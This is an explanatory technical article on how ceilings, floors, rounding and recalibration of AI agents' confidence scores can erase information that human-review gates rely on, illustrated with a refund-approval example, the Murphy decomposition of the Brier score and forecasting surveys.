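# Why clipped or recalibrated model confidence can lose the information gates need

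## What an action gate does with a confidence score

An action gate is a software rule that allows a proposed action if its confidence score reaches a threshold, and otherwise refuses it or sends it to a person for review. The confidence score is a number meant to express how likely the action is to be right. The idea of such a gate is older than language models. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) connects it to a rejection rule that Chow published in 1970. It has become a practical concern for many more people since companies began running language models as agents, giving them tools to run code, call other programs or send messages.

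An action gate selects which cases a human reviews. According to Amazon Web Services' guidance *Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, reviewers who must approve every action an agent takes end up rubber-stamping them, while an agent whose actions nobody reviews has no limits. Most deployments fall somewhere between. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that, in a sample of nearly a million tool calls by the company's own models, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Microsoft's advice on extracting data from invoices, for example, is to send a document to manual review if the confidence score for the total is under 0.80.

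### A refund, from proposal to payment

A customer tells an online shop that a kettle arrived broken and asks for the $60 back. Handling this request is a typical job for an agent. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* gives refund approval as an example of work that needs judgment about exceptions. It also lists large refunds among the actions that should trigger human oversight until people have more reason to trust the agent.

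The shop's assistant reads the message, looks up the order and proposes a $60 refund. A component then gives the proposal a confidence score, say 0.98. A line of code lowers any score above 0.95 to 0.95 before passing it to the gate. The lowered score is still above the gate's threshold of 0.90, so the system pays the customer. If the score had been 0.85, a member of staff would have opened the case instead.

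A gate can combine a confidence threshold with other checks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule that escalates a case to a human if the estimated chance of success falls below a threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if it costs more than a set budget. Only the threshold check depends on the score, so clipping or recalibrating the score doesn't affect the other two.

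Someone also has to be able to establish afterwards, through an audit or a reviewer's verdict, whether the refund was right. Otherwise nobody can check the score. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) studies this kind of gate. In that study, a program compared a small model's answers to 10,705 test questions with reference answers and marked 81% of them correct. This 81% is the base rate, the proportion of all cases in which the model is right.

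### Where the score comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to prompt the model for the probability that its answer is right, as a number between 0 and 1. A system can also compute a score from the token log-probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to each word or word fragment as it wrote. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) averages them and converts the average back into a probability. Another method is to put the same question to the model several times and take the share of samples that agree with the most common answer, so seven matching answers out of ten give a score of 0.7. A separate model call, known as an LLM judge, can also grade the answer against the question. Developers with access to the model's internal state can train a small classifier, or probe, to predict from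 that state whether the answer is correct.

These methods differ in how much computation and access they need. *Confidence over Time* (2026) notes that repeated sampling takes several runs of the model, and a company that rents a model over the internet often gets neither its internal state nor its token probabilities. The methods differ even more in how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. Alves and Vermeersch point out that a language model picks each token based on the ones before it, and that no quantity in this process is the chance that the finished answer is right. None of the methods produces that probability by construction either, so engineers adjust the scores.

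### What the code does to it

A clamp replaces every value beyond a limit with the limit. A ceiling is a clamp at the top, like the 0.95 in the kettle case, and a floor is one at the bottom. Rounding moves each value to the nearest point on a coarser grid, so 0.866 and 0.874 both become 0.87.

The other usual changes are forms of recalibration, and an engineer fits them to past cases with known outcomes:

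- Temperature scaling divides the model's logits, its raw scores before conversion to probabilities, by one fitted number *T*; a *T* above 1 makes the model less confident.
- Platt scaling passes the raw score *z* through a fitted logistic curve, 1/(1 + e^−(*az* + *b*)), with a slope *a* and an intercept *b*.
- Histogram binning divides the scale into a few ranges and gives every score in a range the same new value, the share of past cases there that were right.
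- Isotonic regression fits the best non-decreasing step function to the past outcomes, which amounts, as *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) explains, to binning with the edges learned from the data.

Most of this machinery exists because models tend to be overconfident. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared a small image classifier of an older design with a much deeper and more accurate one. The older network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy, while the newer network's confidence was well above its accuracy. Language models are often overconfident too, though less uniformly. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) gave eight language models decisions with known human answers, such as whether a lender would approve a loan or a guest would cancel a hotel booking, and inferred each model's estimate of its own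 accuracy from how often it chose to escalate. The estimate was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). But Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5-mini were underconfident in most conditions, so a blanket discount on confidence would have made their estimates less accurate.

Other reasons are more mundane. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so code that turns probabilities back into logits has to keep them away from zero. *Probability calibration*, from the documentation of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, describes adding a tiny constant to do this, and a floor also works. Rounding makes scores easier to store and display. An engineer who has seen a model give a wrong answer a score of 1.00 may add a ceiling so that nobody downstream reads the score as certainty. Each of these aims is reasonable, and a code reviewer would probably approve any of the changes.

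### Calibration and discrimination

Someone who sets a threshold of 0.90 wants the score to have two properties, which are easily confused. The first is calibration, which means that nine in ten of the refunds scored 0.9 should turn out right. More generally, if *c* is the score and *Y* is 1 for a right case and 0 for a wrong one, then Pr(*Y* = 1 | *c* = *p*) = *p* for every value *p* that the score takes. The second is discrimination, which means that right cases get higher scores than wrong ones.

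Suppose the shop's assistant proposes 1,000 refunds in a month and 810 are right, a base rate of 0.81. The gate receives a score of 0.95 for 600 of the refunds, of which 540 are right, and a score of 0.70 for the other 400, of which 270 are right.

With the threshold at 0.90, the gate lets 600 refunds through. Coverage, the share of cases that pass without review, is therefore 60%. Of the refunds the shop pays automatically, 90% are right, compared with 81% overall. Mistakes are more common in the review queue, where someone will check them: 130 of the 400 cases there are wrong, almost one in three. Real gates can do better. Alves and Vermeersch used a probe as the source of the score and set the threshold at 0.53. They reached 62% coverage with 95% of the automated answers correct, and 43% of the answers left for review were wrong.

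The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, one sorts the cases into bins by score, takes the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of right cases, ignores the sign, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its number of cases:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin ÷ all cases) × |share right in bin − average score in bin|

The shop's score is 0.05 too high in one group (0.95 against 0.90) and 0.025 too high in the other (0.70 against 0.675), so its ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.025 = 0.04. Guo and colleagues found ECEs between 0.04 and 0.10 for most of the uncorrected image and text classifiers they tested. ECE depends somewhat on the number of bins and where their edges fall, and Lin and colleagues warn that this choice can change which of two methods looks better.

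The common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right case has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The shop's score has an AUROC of about 0.68. Microsoft (2026) uses this measure to judge the confidence scores that its data-extraction service attaches to each field.

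If the shop instead gave every refund a score of 0.81, the new score would be perfectly calibrated, because exactly 81% of the refunds are right. Its ECE would be zero, better than the old score's 0.04. Yet it would be useless to the gate. Every pair of cases would tie, so AUROC would be 0.5. The gate would pay all 1,000 refunds, including the 190 wrong ones, at any threshold up to 0.81, and none at any higher threshold. Alves and Vermeersch list this constant score beside their methods for comparison, with an ECE of zero and a resolution of zero. Resolution is the part of the Brier score (a measure of squared error) that rewards telling cases apart.

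Conversely, scores can be badly calibrated and still separate right refunds from wrong ones. If every right refund scored 0.02 and every wrong one 0.01, the ECE in ten equal bins would be about 0.79. But AUROC would be 1, and a gate with its threshold at 0.015 would pay all 810 right refunds and hold back all 190 wrong ones.

Milder versions of both cases occur in practice. In the experiments of Alves and Vermeersch, the confidence that the model stated with its answer had an ECE of 0.07 and an AUROC of 0.57, hardly better than chance, while the probe had a much worse ECE of 0.22 but an AUROC of 0.88. A team that chose between them on ECE alone would pick the wrong one. Weather forecasters have long treated calibration and discrimination as separate qualities, which they call reliability and resolution. Zhu and Ebert, in guidance on checking forecasts, write that statistical correction can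 in principle always repair reliability, but that correcting forecasts to match later observations cannot improve resolution.

### What moving the threshold can repair

Changing the scores does not always make a gate worse, because the shop can change the threshold too. Suppose recalibration turns the shop's 0.95 into 0.90 and its 0.70 into 0.675, which reduces the ECE to zero. Any threshold above 0.675 and up to 0.90 now lets through the same 600 refunds as any threshold above 0.70 and up to 0.95 did before. The shop may have to reset the threshold, but it can still split the cases in every way it could before.

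In the kettle case, by contrast, the ceiling cut the refund's score from 0.98 to 0.95. Suppose it also cut another refund's score from 0.96 to 0.95. If the shop later wants to pay automatically only when the original score was above 0.97, no gate setting can do it, because both refunds now have the same score. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (Sun, Sun and Geng, 2026) makes the general point that a fixed threshold must accept or hold back all cases with equal scores together. The shop has lost useful information only if refunds scored 0.98 are right more often than those scored 0.96. In that case, only a copy of the original scores would restore it.

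If moving the threshold can undo the effect of a step between the model and the gate, the gate can still make the same decisions. If the step merges scores that no threshold can then separate, the loss depends on how much useful information the differences between those scores carried.

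## Calculating what a change removes with the Murphy decomposition

An engineer can measure the information that a merge removes, starting with the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right case and 0 for a wrong one. A lower Brier score is better. In the refund shop, a right refund with a confidence score of 0.95 adds (1 − 0.95)² = 0.0025 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.95² = 0.9025. The Brier score over all 1,000 refunds is 0.1435. It would be 0.1539 if the shop gave every refund a confidence score of 0.81.

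So the Brier score ranks the useful score above the useless one, which ECE did not do. But it combines calibration and discrimination in one number, so if it rises after a code change, the shop can't tell which of the two got worse.

### From one score to three terms

In *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three terms, which measure the uncertainty of the events, the reliability of the forecasts and the resolution of the forecasts. His proof was long and, according to Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, involved geometry and solving a series of quadratic equations. The supplement to *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives the same decomposition in a few lines of school algebra.

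Put all cases with the same score into one group. Let *p* be the group's score, *q* the share of its cases that are right, and *w* the group's share of all cases. A share *q* of the group then has a squared error of (1 − *p*)², and the remaining 1 − *q* has a squared error of *p*². The group's average is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *p*² − 2*pq* + *q*

Adding and subtracting *q*² turns this into

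(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The first piece is the squared gap between what the score states and what happened. The second is the scatter of outcomes inside the group. If 90% of a group's cases are right, this piece is 0.09 whatever number the system attaches to them. Averaging over all groups gives

Brier = Σ *w*(*p* − *q*)² + Σ *w* *q*(1 − *q*)

*Calibeating* (2022) calls the second sum the refinement score and describes it as the lowest Brier score achievable by relabelling the groups.

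The last step brings in the base rate, *ȳ*. The weighted average of the *q*'s is *ȳ*, and the weighted average of their squares is *ȳ*² plus their variance, Σ *w*(*q* − *ȳ*)². The second sum therefore equals *ȳ*(1 − *ȳ*) − Σ *w*(*q* − *ȳ*)², and the whole becomes

Brier = Σ *w*(*p* − *q*)² − Σ *w*(*q* − *ȳ*)² + *ȳ*(1 − *ȳ*)

or, in words, reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. The naming is a little awkward, because a *high* reliability term means *poor* calibration. Resolution carries a minus sign because it lowers the Brier score, so more of it is better. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, and no treatment of the scores can alter it.

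The score *p* appears only in the reliability term. Resolution depends on which cases share a score, but not on the score's value.

For the shop, the reliability term is 0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.025² = 0.00175. Resolution is 0.6 × (0.90 − 0.81)² + 0.4 × (0.675 − 0.81)² = 0.01215. Uncertainty is 0.81 × 0.19 = 0.1539. Together they give 0.00175 − 0.01215 + 0.1539 = 0.1435, as before.

Siegert offers a check that needs none of these sums. It computes the Brier score three times: for the original scores, for scores replaced by the observed share of correct cases in their group, and for the base rate given to every case. In the shop these are 0.1435, 0.14175 and 0.1539. The first minus the second is the reliability term, the third minus the second is resolution, and the third alone is uncertainty. The same subtraction works with other scoring rules. The check needs several cases per score, because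 if every case has a different score, resolution equals uncertainty however poor the scores are.

Splitting the score this way can show differences that a calibration measure misses. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a model's stated confidence, a score based on consensus in its behaviour, and an internal signal. Their ECEs were 0.036, 0.043 and 0.037, too close to tell apart statistically, yet the consensus score had more than double the resolution of the stated confidence. The comparison is rough because the pooled figures come from a different set of questions for each signal, but the gap is large enough to deserve attention.

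The terms can also show why some forecasts are worse than others. In *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, Pohle (2020) applied a general form of the decomposition to US professional forecasters' predictions of inflation and growth. Their forecasts for the next quarter were much worse than those for the current quarter. Pohle found no sign of miscalibration and traced the drop to resolution. The forecasters had too little information about the next quarter, so recalibrating their forecasts would not have helped.

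### What a merge costs

Suppose a clamp gives two groups, *a* and *b*, the same new score. They become one group, in which the share right is the weighted average

*q* = (*w*ₐ*q*ₐ + *w*_b*q*_b) ÷ (*w*ₐ + *w*_b)

Before the merge, the two groups contributed *w*ₐ(*q*ₐ − *ȳ*)² + *w*_b(*q*_b − *ȳ*)² to resolution. Afterwards they contribute (*w*ₐ + *w*_b)(*q* − *ȳ*)². Subtracting the new contribution from the old one makes the base rate cancel, and leaves

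loss of resolution = *w*ₐ(*q*ₐ − *q*)² + *w*_b(*q*_b − *q*)² = [*w*ₐ*w*_b ÷ (*w*ₐ + *w*_b)] × (*q*ₐ − *q*_b)²

This is the weighted variance of the two observed frequencies around their common value. If a change merges more than two groups, each additional group adds a term of the same form to the middle expression.

The loss can't be negative, and it is zero only if the two groups were right equally often. The formula doesn't use the scores, so merging 0.60 with 0.95 removes nothing if 85% of the cases at each score are right. The loss is proportional to the square of the difference between how often the two groups were right, so a gap of 30 percentage points produces a loss a hundred times as large as a gap of 3 between groups of the same sizes.

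In the shop, merging both groups removes 0.6 × 0.4 × (0.90 − 0.675)² = 0.01215, which is all of the resolution. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives a more extreme example. Half of the cases have a 90% chance of a positive outcome and the other half have a 10% chance, but every case gets a score of 0.5. This score is perfectly calibrated, but it loses 0.16 of resolution out of an uncertainty of 0.25.

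Weather services deliberately merge scores when they publish probabilities in a few broad categories. In *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe describe this as recalibration with a staircase function. They measure the loss by how much worse the Brier score is for the simplified forecast than for the original.

### Why recalibration cannot add resolution

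If a recalibration step uses only the old score as input, cases that had the same score before must have the same score afterwards. The step can therefore change a group's score or merge the group with another, but it can't split a group. Changing scores without merging groups affects only the reliability term, while merging lowers resolution or leaves it unchanged. This explains the rule from Zhu and Ebert, discussed earlier, that recalibration can repair reliability but never add resolution. The best it can do is set each group's score to its observed frequency, which brings the reliability term to zero. For the shop, this gives a Brier score of 0.14175, the lowest that any curve fitted to those two scores can reach.

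*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) proves the rule for every strictly proper scoring rule, meaning every rule under which a forecaster gets the best expected result only by stating the true probabilities. The proof uses the idea of sufficiency. One forecast is sufficient for another if someone who has only the first could produce, with random draws if necessary, a forecast that has the same statistical relation to the outcomes as the second. A score is sufficient for any function of itself, because anyone who has the score can apply the function. When one forecast is sufficient for another, the second has the resolution of the first minus an average divergence between the outcome probabilities given each forecast. For the Brier score this divergence is a squared difference, which gives the merging formula for any number of groups and for continuous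 scores.

The total score can improve even when a change removes resolution. Bröcker points out that if forecasts are unreliable, the less informed one may get the better overall score. Suppose 300 of 1,000 actions score 0.98 and 90% of them are right, while another 200 score 1.00 and 94% of them are right. A ceiling of 0.92 merges the two groups and removes 0.00019 of resolution, but it also cuts the reliability term by 0.00263 because the scores are now much closer to the observed accuracy. The Brier score improves by 0.00244, so a dashboard that tracks only that score would show the ceiling as an improvement. Replacing 0.98 with 0.90 and 1.00 with 0.94 would have improved the score slightly more and kept the groups apart.

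A system compresses all its information about a case into one score. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado call the information lost in this step the grouping term, and a rise in it lowers resolution by the same amount. They write the recalibrated score as *g*(*S*), a function of the old score *S*, and show that the choice of *g* affects only the reliability term as measured against *S*. Reducing the grouping term requires changing the score itself so that it retains more information.

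They also tested this on artificial data, where they knew the true probability of every case. They compared a score built from one variable, a score built from two, and a score reduced to a few levels. Recalibration brought the reliability term close to zero for all three and left the grouping term essentially unchanged. Adding the second variable cut the grouping term substantially, and reducing the score to a few levels raised it.

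The rule gives the most that recalibration can repair, and a curve fitted to limited data may do worse. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado averaged two models' scores on a German dataset of credit applicants, then recalibrated the average using a separate set of cases. On the test cases, the Brier score worsened from 0.17 to 0.18, and the log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily, worsened from 0.52 to 0.75.

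The rule also requires that the old score be the only input. Suppose 300 of 1,000 actions score 0.80, half of them database lookups that are right 90% of the time and half refunds that are right 70% of the time. A recalibrator that also sees the type of action can give the lookups 0.90 and the refunds 0.70, which adds 0.3 × 0.1² = 0.003 to the resolution. This gain comes from the new input, so a vendor who reports better discrimination "after calibration" has probably either added such an input or changed the score.

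### Resolution ignores direction

Resolution measures how much the frequency of being right varies between groups. It doesn't depend on whether higher scores go with higher frequencies. *Forecast verification*, an online guide to checking forecasts, says that a system whose forecasts are wrong still has resolution if it separates one type of outcome from another.

Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, give an extreme example of this with a score that is 0 for every positive case and 1 for every negative one. Its resolution equals the uncertainty, which is the maximum, and its reliability term is 1. In the shop, a gate that acts on high scores would pay all 190 wrong refunds and hold back all 810 right ones. The score still separates right refunds from wrong ones completely, so subtracting it from 1 would give a perfect gate, but moving the threshold can't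 reverse the scores.

Smaller reversals are easier to miss. Suppose 70% of the cases scored 0.80 are right and 80% of those scored 0.75 are right. Merging the two groups lowers resolution, but a gate loses only the option to pass the worse group and hold back the better one. So the loss of resolution fairly measures the damage to a gate only where the observed frequency rises with the score. To check this, an auditor should look at the order of the frequencies, or at AUROC, which would be 0 for the score that is always wrong.

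If the scores already rank cases correctly, recalibration should preserve that ranking. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove that after any non-decreasing change to the scores, each threshold on the new score selects the same cases as some threshold on the old one. Such a change therefore creates no new gates, and it removes old ones only where it gives different scores the same value.

### A ceiling and a temperature change on the same 1,000 actions

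Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions and gives each one of four scores, all calibrated. The table shows what two changes do to the scores. The first caps them at 0.95. The second halves their log-odds, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), which is temperature scaling with *T* = 2.

| Actions | Right | Original score | With a ceiling of 0.95 | With log-odds halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 |
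| 300 | 240 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.667 |
| 300 | 288 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.830 |
| 200 | 199 | 0.995 | 0.95 | 0.934 |

In all, 827 actions are right, so the base rate is 0.827 and the uncertainty is 0.827 × 0.173 = 0.14307. The resolution of the original scores is

0.2 × (0.50 − 0.827)² + 0.3 × (0.80 − 0.827)² + 0.3 × (0.96 − 0.827)² + 0.2 × (0.995 − 0.827)² = 0.03256

The reliability term is zero, so the Brier score is 0.14307 − 0.03256, or 0.11052 before rounding the terms.

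The ceiling merges the top two groups. By the merging formula, this reduces resolution by (0.3 × 0.2 ÷ 0.5) × (0.995 − 0.96)² = 0.00015, less than half a percent of the total. The merged group is right in 487 of 500 cases, or 97.4%, but its score is now 0.95, which adds 0.00029 to the reliability term. Halving the log-odds merges no groups, so resolution is unchanged, but it moves the scores much too close to 0.5 and raises the reliability term to 0.01112.

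| | Original | Ceiling | Log-odds halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability term | 0 | 0.00029 | 0.01112 |
| Resolution | 0.03256 | 0.03241 | 0.03256 |
| Uncertainty | 0.14307 | 0.14307 | 0.14307 |
| Brier score | 0.11052 | 0.11095 | 0.12163 |

The ceiling barely worsens the Brier score, while the temperature change worsens it about 25 times as much. A gate might require a score of at least 0.99 if the actions are hard to undo. With the original scores, that gate passes 200 actions, with one expected error.

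With the ceiling in place, the gate passes nothing. If the owner lowers the threshold to 0.95, the gate passes 500 actions with 13 expected errors, which raises the error rate among automated actions from 0.5% to 2.6%. No threshold can restore the old gate, because the 200 safest actions now have the same confidence score as 300 others.

With the log-odds halved, a gate left at 0.99 also passes nothing, so an unannounced temperature change would send every action to review. But the owner can apply the same change to the threshold. A probability of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1. Halving the log-odds takes the square root of the odds, giving about 9.95 to 1, or a probability of 0.909. A gate at 0.909 passes the same 200 actions as before, with the same one expected error.

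### An average over thresholds nobody uses

The change removes very little resolution but still ruins the gate, because resolution is an average over all cases, while a gate depends on how well the score separates cases near its threshold.

The Brier score is also the average loss across users with every possible decision threshold, all weighted equally, as *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) explains. Baranovski (2026) derives a similar result differently in *One Curve, Different Weights* and notes that a 90% threshold counts as much as a 5% threshold, even for someone who uses only one of them.

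This explains why the number in the example is small. Suppose the engineer recalibrates the merged group from 0.95 to its true frequency of 0.974, so that only the loss of resolution remains. A gate at 0.96 or below still passes the same actions as with the original scores, and a gate above 0.995 still passes none. Only thresholds between 0.96 and 0.995, which is 3.5% of the scale, give a different result. The average spreads the loss at these thresholds over the whole scale, so it understates the loss for a gate at 0.99.

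Switching to AUROC doesn't solve the problem. AUROC falls by only about 0.007 under the ceiling, and Baranovski shows that it is also an average over cutoffs, which gives equal weight to acting on the top 10% of cases, the top 20%, and so on.

Because resolution is an average, it can also fall substantially without affecting the gate. Suppose the code has a floor of 0.80 instead of a ceiling. The floor raises the 200 scores of 0.50 to 0.80, making them indistinguishable from the 300 scores already there. This removes 0.0108 of resolution, a third of the total and more than 70 times what the ceiling removed, but the gate at 0.99 still passes the same 200 actions with one expected error.

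A gate's owner can use the loss of resolution as a first check. If the loss, calculated from the true frequencies, is exactly zero, the change merged only scores at which actions were right equally often. Otherwise, the owner needs to count how many actions pass the threshold and how many of those are wrong, then see how closely a new threshold can match those two numbers after the change. Whether the remaining difference is acceptable depends on how much harm an error does and how much work a review takes. A change can affect two gates very differently even if they receive the same scores. At a threshold of 0.90, the gate in the example passes 500 actions with 13 expected errors both before and after the ceiling, so its owner loses only the option of tightening it later.

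## Clamps, ceilings and rounding

A ceiling is usually a single expression in a pipeline, such as min(score, 0.95). An engineer may write it next to the model call long before anyone chooses the gate's threshold, and whoever sets the threshold may never see it. Every case that originally scored 0.95 or more then reaches the gate with a score of 0.95. Thresholds below 0.95 work as before, but any threshold above 0.95 holds back every case.

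A floor such as max(score, 0.50) gives all cases at or below 0.50 the same score, so a gate with a threshold under 0.50 lets every action through. This failure is more dangerous than a gate that blocks every action, because staff soon complain about blocked actions but may not notice when a gate lets everything through.

### When the threshold equals the ceiling

People like round numbers, so the threshold and the ceiling can easily be the same. If both are 0.95, a gate that requires a score of *at least* 0.95 passes every case whose original score was 0.95 or more, while a gate that requires a score *greater than* 0.95 passes nothing. In the earlier example of 1,000 actions, the first gate would pass 500. Escalation rules have the same problem. "Review if the score is below 0.95" lets through the same cases as the first gate, and "review if the score is 0.95 or below" sends every case to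 review.

Without a ceiling, the two rules differ only for cases that score exactly 0.95, and there may be none. So a programmer who swaps one comparison sign for the other has little reason to expect a change.

Even the "at least" rule can fail. Computers can't store 0.95 exactly, and its 32-bit version is slightly lower than its 64-bit version. If the model code applies the ceiling in 32-bit and the gate compares the result with a 64-bit 0.95, every capped case is slightly below the threshold and goes to review.

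### Limits in prompts, rounding and missing tokens

A prompt can also set a ceiling, for instance by telling the model never to state more than 95% confidence. If the model follows this literally, it states 95% wherever it would have stated 96% to 100%, and no case passes a gate set above 0.95. The model may also lower its other scores, or it may sometimes break the rule. If it does break the rule, a gate at 0.97 passes only cases where it did so. The logs don't record what the model would have stated without the instruction, so an engineer has to run the same sample of cases with and without it and compare the scores.

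Unlike a ceiling, rounding can raise a score as well as lower it. The table shows the lowest original score that passes an "at least" gate after rounding to the nearest tenth, twentieth or hundredth.

| Gate set at | Rounded to tenths | Rounded to twentieths | Rounded to hundredths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.875 | 0.895 |
| 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.925 | 0.915 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.975 | 0.985 |
| 0.999 | 0.95 | 0.975 | 0.995 |

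Rounding confidence to tenths leaves only eleven values, and every threshold above 0.90 passes the same cases, because scores of 0.95 and above all become 1.0. An owner who sets the gate at 0.99 means to accept at most a 1% chance of error, but if the original scores are calibrated, the gate accepts actions with a 5% chance. Rounding to hundredths does the same to a gate at 0.999, which then passes cases at 0.995. Labels such as "high", "medium" and "low" are a coarser form of rounding, and some models state only a few round numbers to begin with.

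Interfaces that return only the most likely tokens can also merge different confidence levels into one score, which is harder to spot. Suppose an LLM judge answers "yes" or "no" to whether a refund is right, and the system divides the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". If the interface returns only five tokens with their probabilities, "no" may be missing from the list in an easy case. Code that treats a missing token as impossible then computes a score of 1, whether the true probability of "no" was 0.001 or 0.00001. Both cases pass at any threshold, even though a threshold of 0.9999 should have stopped the first. If "yes" is missing instead, the score is always 0.

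The returned list limits the missing token's probability in two ways. It can't exceed the probability of the last token on the list, or what remains after subtracting all five listed probabilities from 1. If the fifth token has a probability of 0.0004, "no" has at most 0.0004. Using that number instead of zero gives a score that is, if anything, too low.

### The case for a limit

Limiting confidence scores can make sense when they will be graded. Under the logarithmic score, or log loss, the penalty is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability given to what actually happened. For a wrong case, the penalty is 3.0 at a confidence of 0.95, 6.9 at 0.999, and infinite at 1. The Brier score never exceeds 1 for a case.

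A ceiling therefore trades a slightly higher loss on right cases for a much lower loss on wrong ones. Capping scores of 0.999 at 0.95 adds about 0.05 to the log loss for each right case and subtracts 3.9 for each wrong one, so the cap improves the average log loss if more than about 1 in 79 of these cases is wrong. Under the Brier score, it helps only if more than 1 in 39 is wrong, because that score penalizes confident errors less heavily.

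Confident misses can have mundane causes. In the newsletter post *User Says*, the maker of a forecasting bot describes how it misreported a number from the internet, and the resulting forecast wiped out the gains from 16 modestly correct ones.

A ceiling on confidence reduces the evaluation penalty for a wrong answer, but not the loss if that answer passes the gate. If a wrong refund scores 0.999 and the code lowers the score to 0.95, the refund still passes a gate at 0.90, and the shop still loses $60.

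### Two surveys of bot makers

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments for bots and surveys their builders. The tournament score compares each bot's forecast with the geometric mean of its rivals' forecasts. This amounts to comparing logarithms, so a cap could plausibly help.

The autumn 2025 survey seemed to confirm it. *FutureEval Forecasting Bot-Maker Survey* (grace_mclain, 2026) reports responses from 39 developers, 29 of whom had won prizes. Among the winners, capping predictions at a maximum or minimum correlated with score at r = +0.48 (p = 0.005). The numbers are small, though, as about 7 of the top 15 winners capped their predictions, compared with 4 of the other 14.

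The correlation did not reappear in the spring 2026 survey. *What AI forecasting strategy works best*, the Metaculus analysis of that survey, reports r = −0.03 (p = 0.85) between capping and performance across 41 bots. None of the 33 bot features it tested, including capping, was significantly related to performance after correction for multiple tests.

The autumn figure compares winners with one another, while the spring figure covers all responding bots that had forecast at least 100 scored questions. The spring respondents also don't represent the field. The survey covered only 48 of 180 scored bots, and because Metaculus required it for a prize, 62% of these respondents had won one, compared with 28% of all participating owners. A bot ruined by one uncapped mistake was less likely to appear in either sample, which could hide a benefit of capping.

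Chance could also account for much of the difference. With 29 winners, a 95% confidence interval around +0.48 runs from about 0.14 to 0.72. With 41 bots, the interval around −0.03 runs from about −0.33 to 0.28. A small benefit would fit both seasons. No benefit and a lucky autumn would also fit, because among 33 independent features with no effect, there is a 15% chance that at least one has a p-value below 0.005.

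Even a stable correlation would show only that bots whose makers report capping tend to score better. Makers who cap may also be more careful about other things. Makers answered only yes or no, so a cap at 99.9% counts the same as one at 95%. In *Strategy advice from AI forecasting bot makers*, a collection of 37 responses from the spring survey, one maker writes that many bots would benefit from capping. Another had allowed forecasts of 0.1% and 99.9% and thought it made little difference, but had not checked yet.

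Anyone who has a bot's uncapped forecasts and the outcomes can apply the cap afterwards and compute exactly how it would have changed the score, which is more direct than a survey. The result still wouldn't show what the cap does to a gate, because a tournament score averages all forecasts.

### What rounding cost human forecasters

The evidence on rounding is much stronger, though it comes from human forecasters. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 members of the Good Judgment Project made on 380 yes-or-no questions about world politics between 2011 and 2015. The project was competing in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. To test whether the vague terms that intelligence analysts use lose information, the researchers divided the probability scale into bins, moved every forecast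 to the midpoint of its bin and measured how much the Brier score worsened on each question.

The table gives the average increase in the Brier score, with the median in brackets.

| Forecasters | 7 equal bins | 3 bins | 2 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.9% (1.2%) | 11.8% (7.3%) | 31.4% (22.1%) |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% (0.2%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 15.0% (9.9%) |
| Trained, working in groups | 3.3% (2.4%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 48.6% (30.1%) |
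| Superforecasters | 40.4% (10.2%) | 236.1% (54.7%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

Superforecasters are the top 2% of performers in each year. Their averages look extreme partly because their Brier scores started so low that a small absolute rise is a large percentage, so the medians are a better guide. Even so, rounding clearly harms accuracy more for better forecasters. An engineer who finds that rounding does no harm to a weak confidence score should test it again after replacing the score with a better one.

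The placement of the bins also matters. US intelligence guidelines use seven unequal bins, with narrow ones at the ends of the scale, such as 95% to 99% for "almost certain". With these bins, the superforecasters' average loss was 6.1% instead of 40.4%. A gate for risky actions works at the top of the scale, so a system that has to round should use its finest steps there.

Rounding sometimes helped at the extremes. The highest of the seven equal bins runs from about 0.86 to 1, and rounding every forecast in it to the midpoint, 0.93, works much like a ceiling. Across all forecasters, this improved the median Brier score by 0.5% and the median logarithmic score by 7.5%, although the average Brier score still got worse. For superforecasters, it worsened the two medians by 32% and 55%. This fits the insurance argument that a limit helps overconfident forecasters and hurts those whose extreme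 forecasts are justified.

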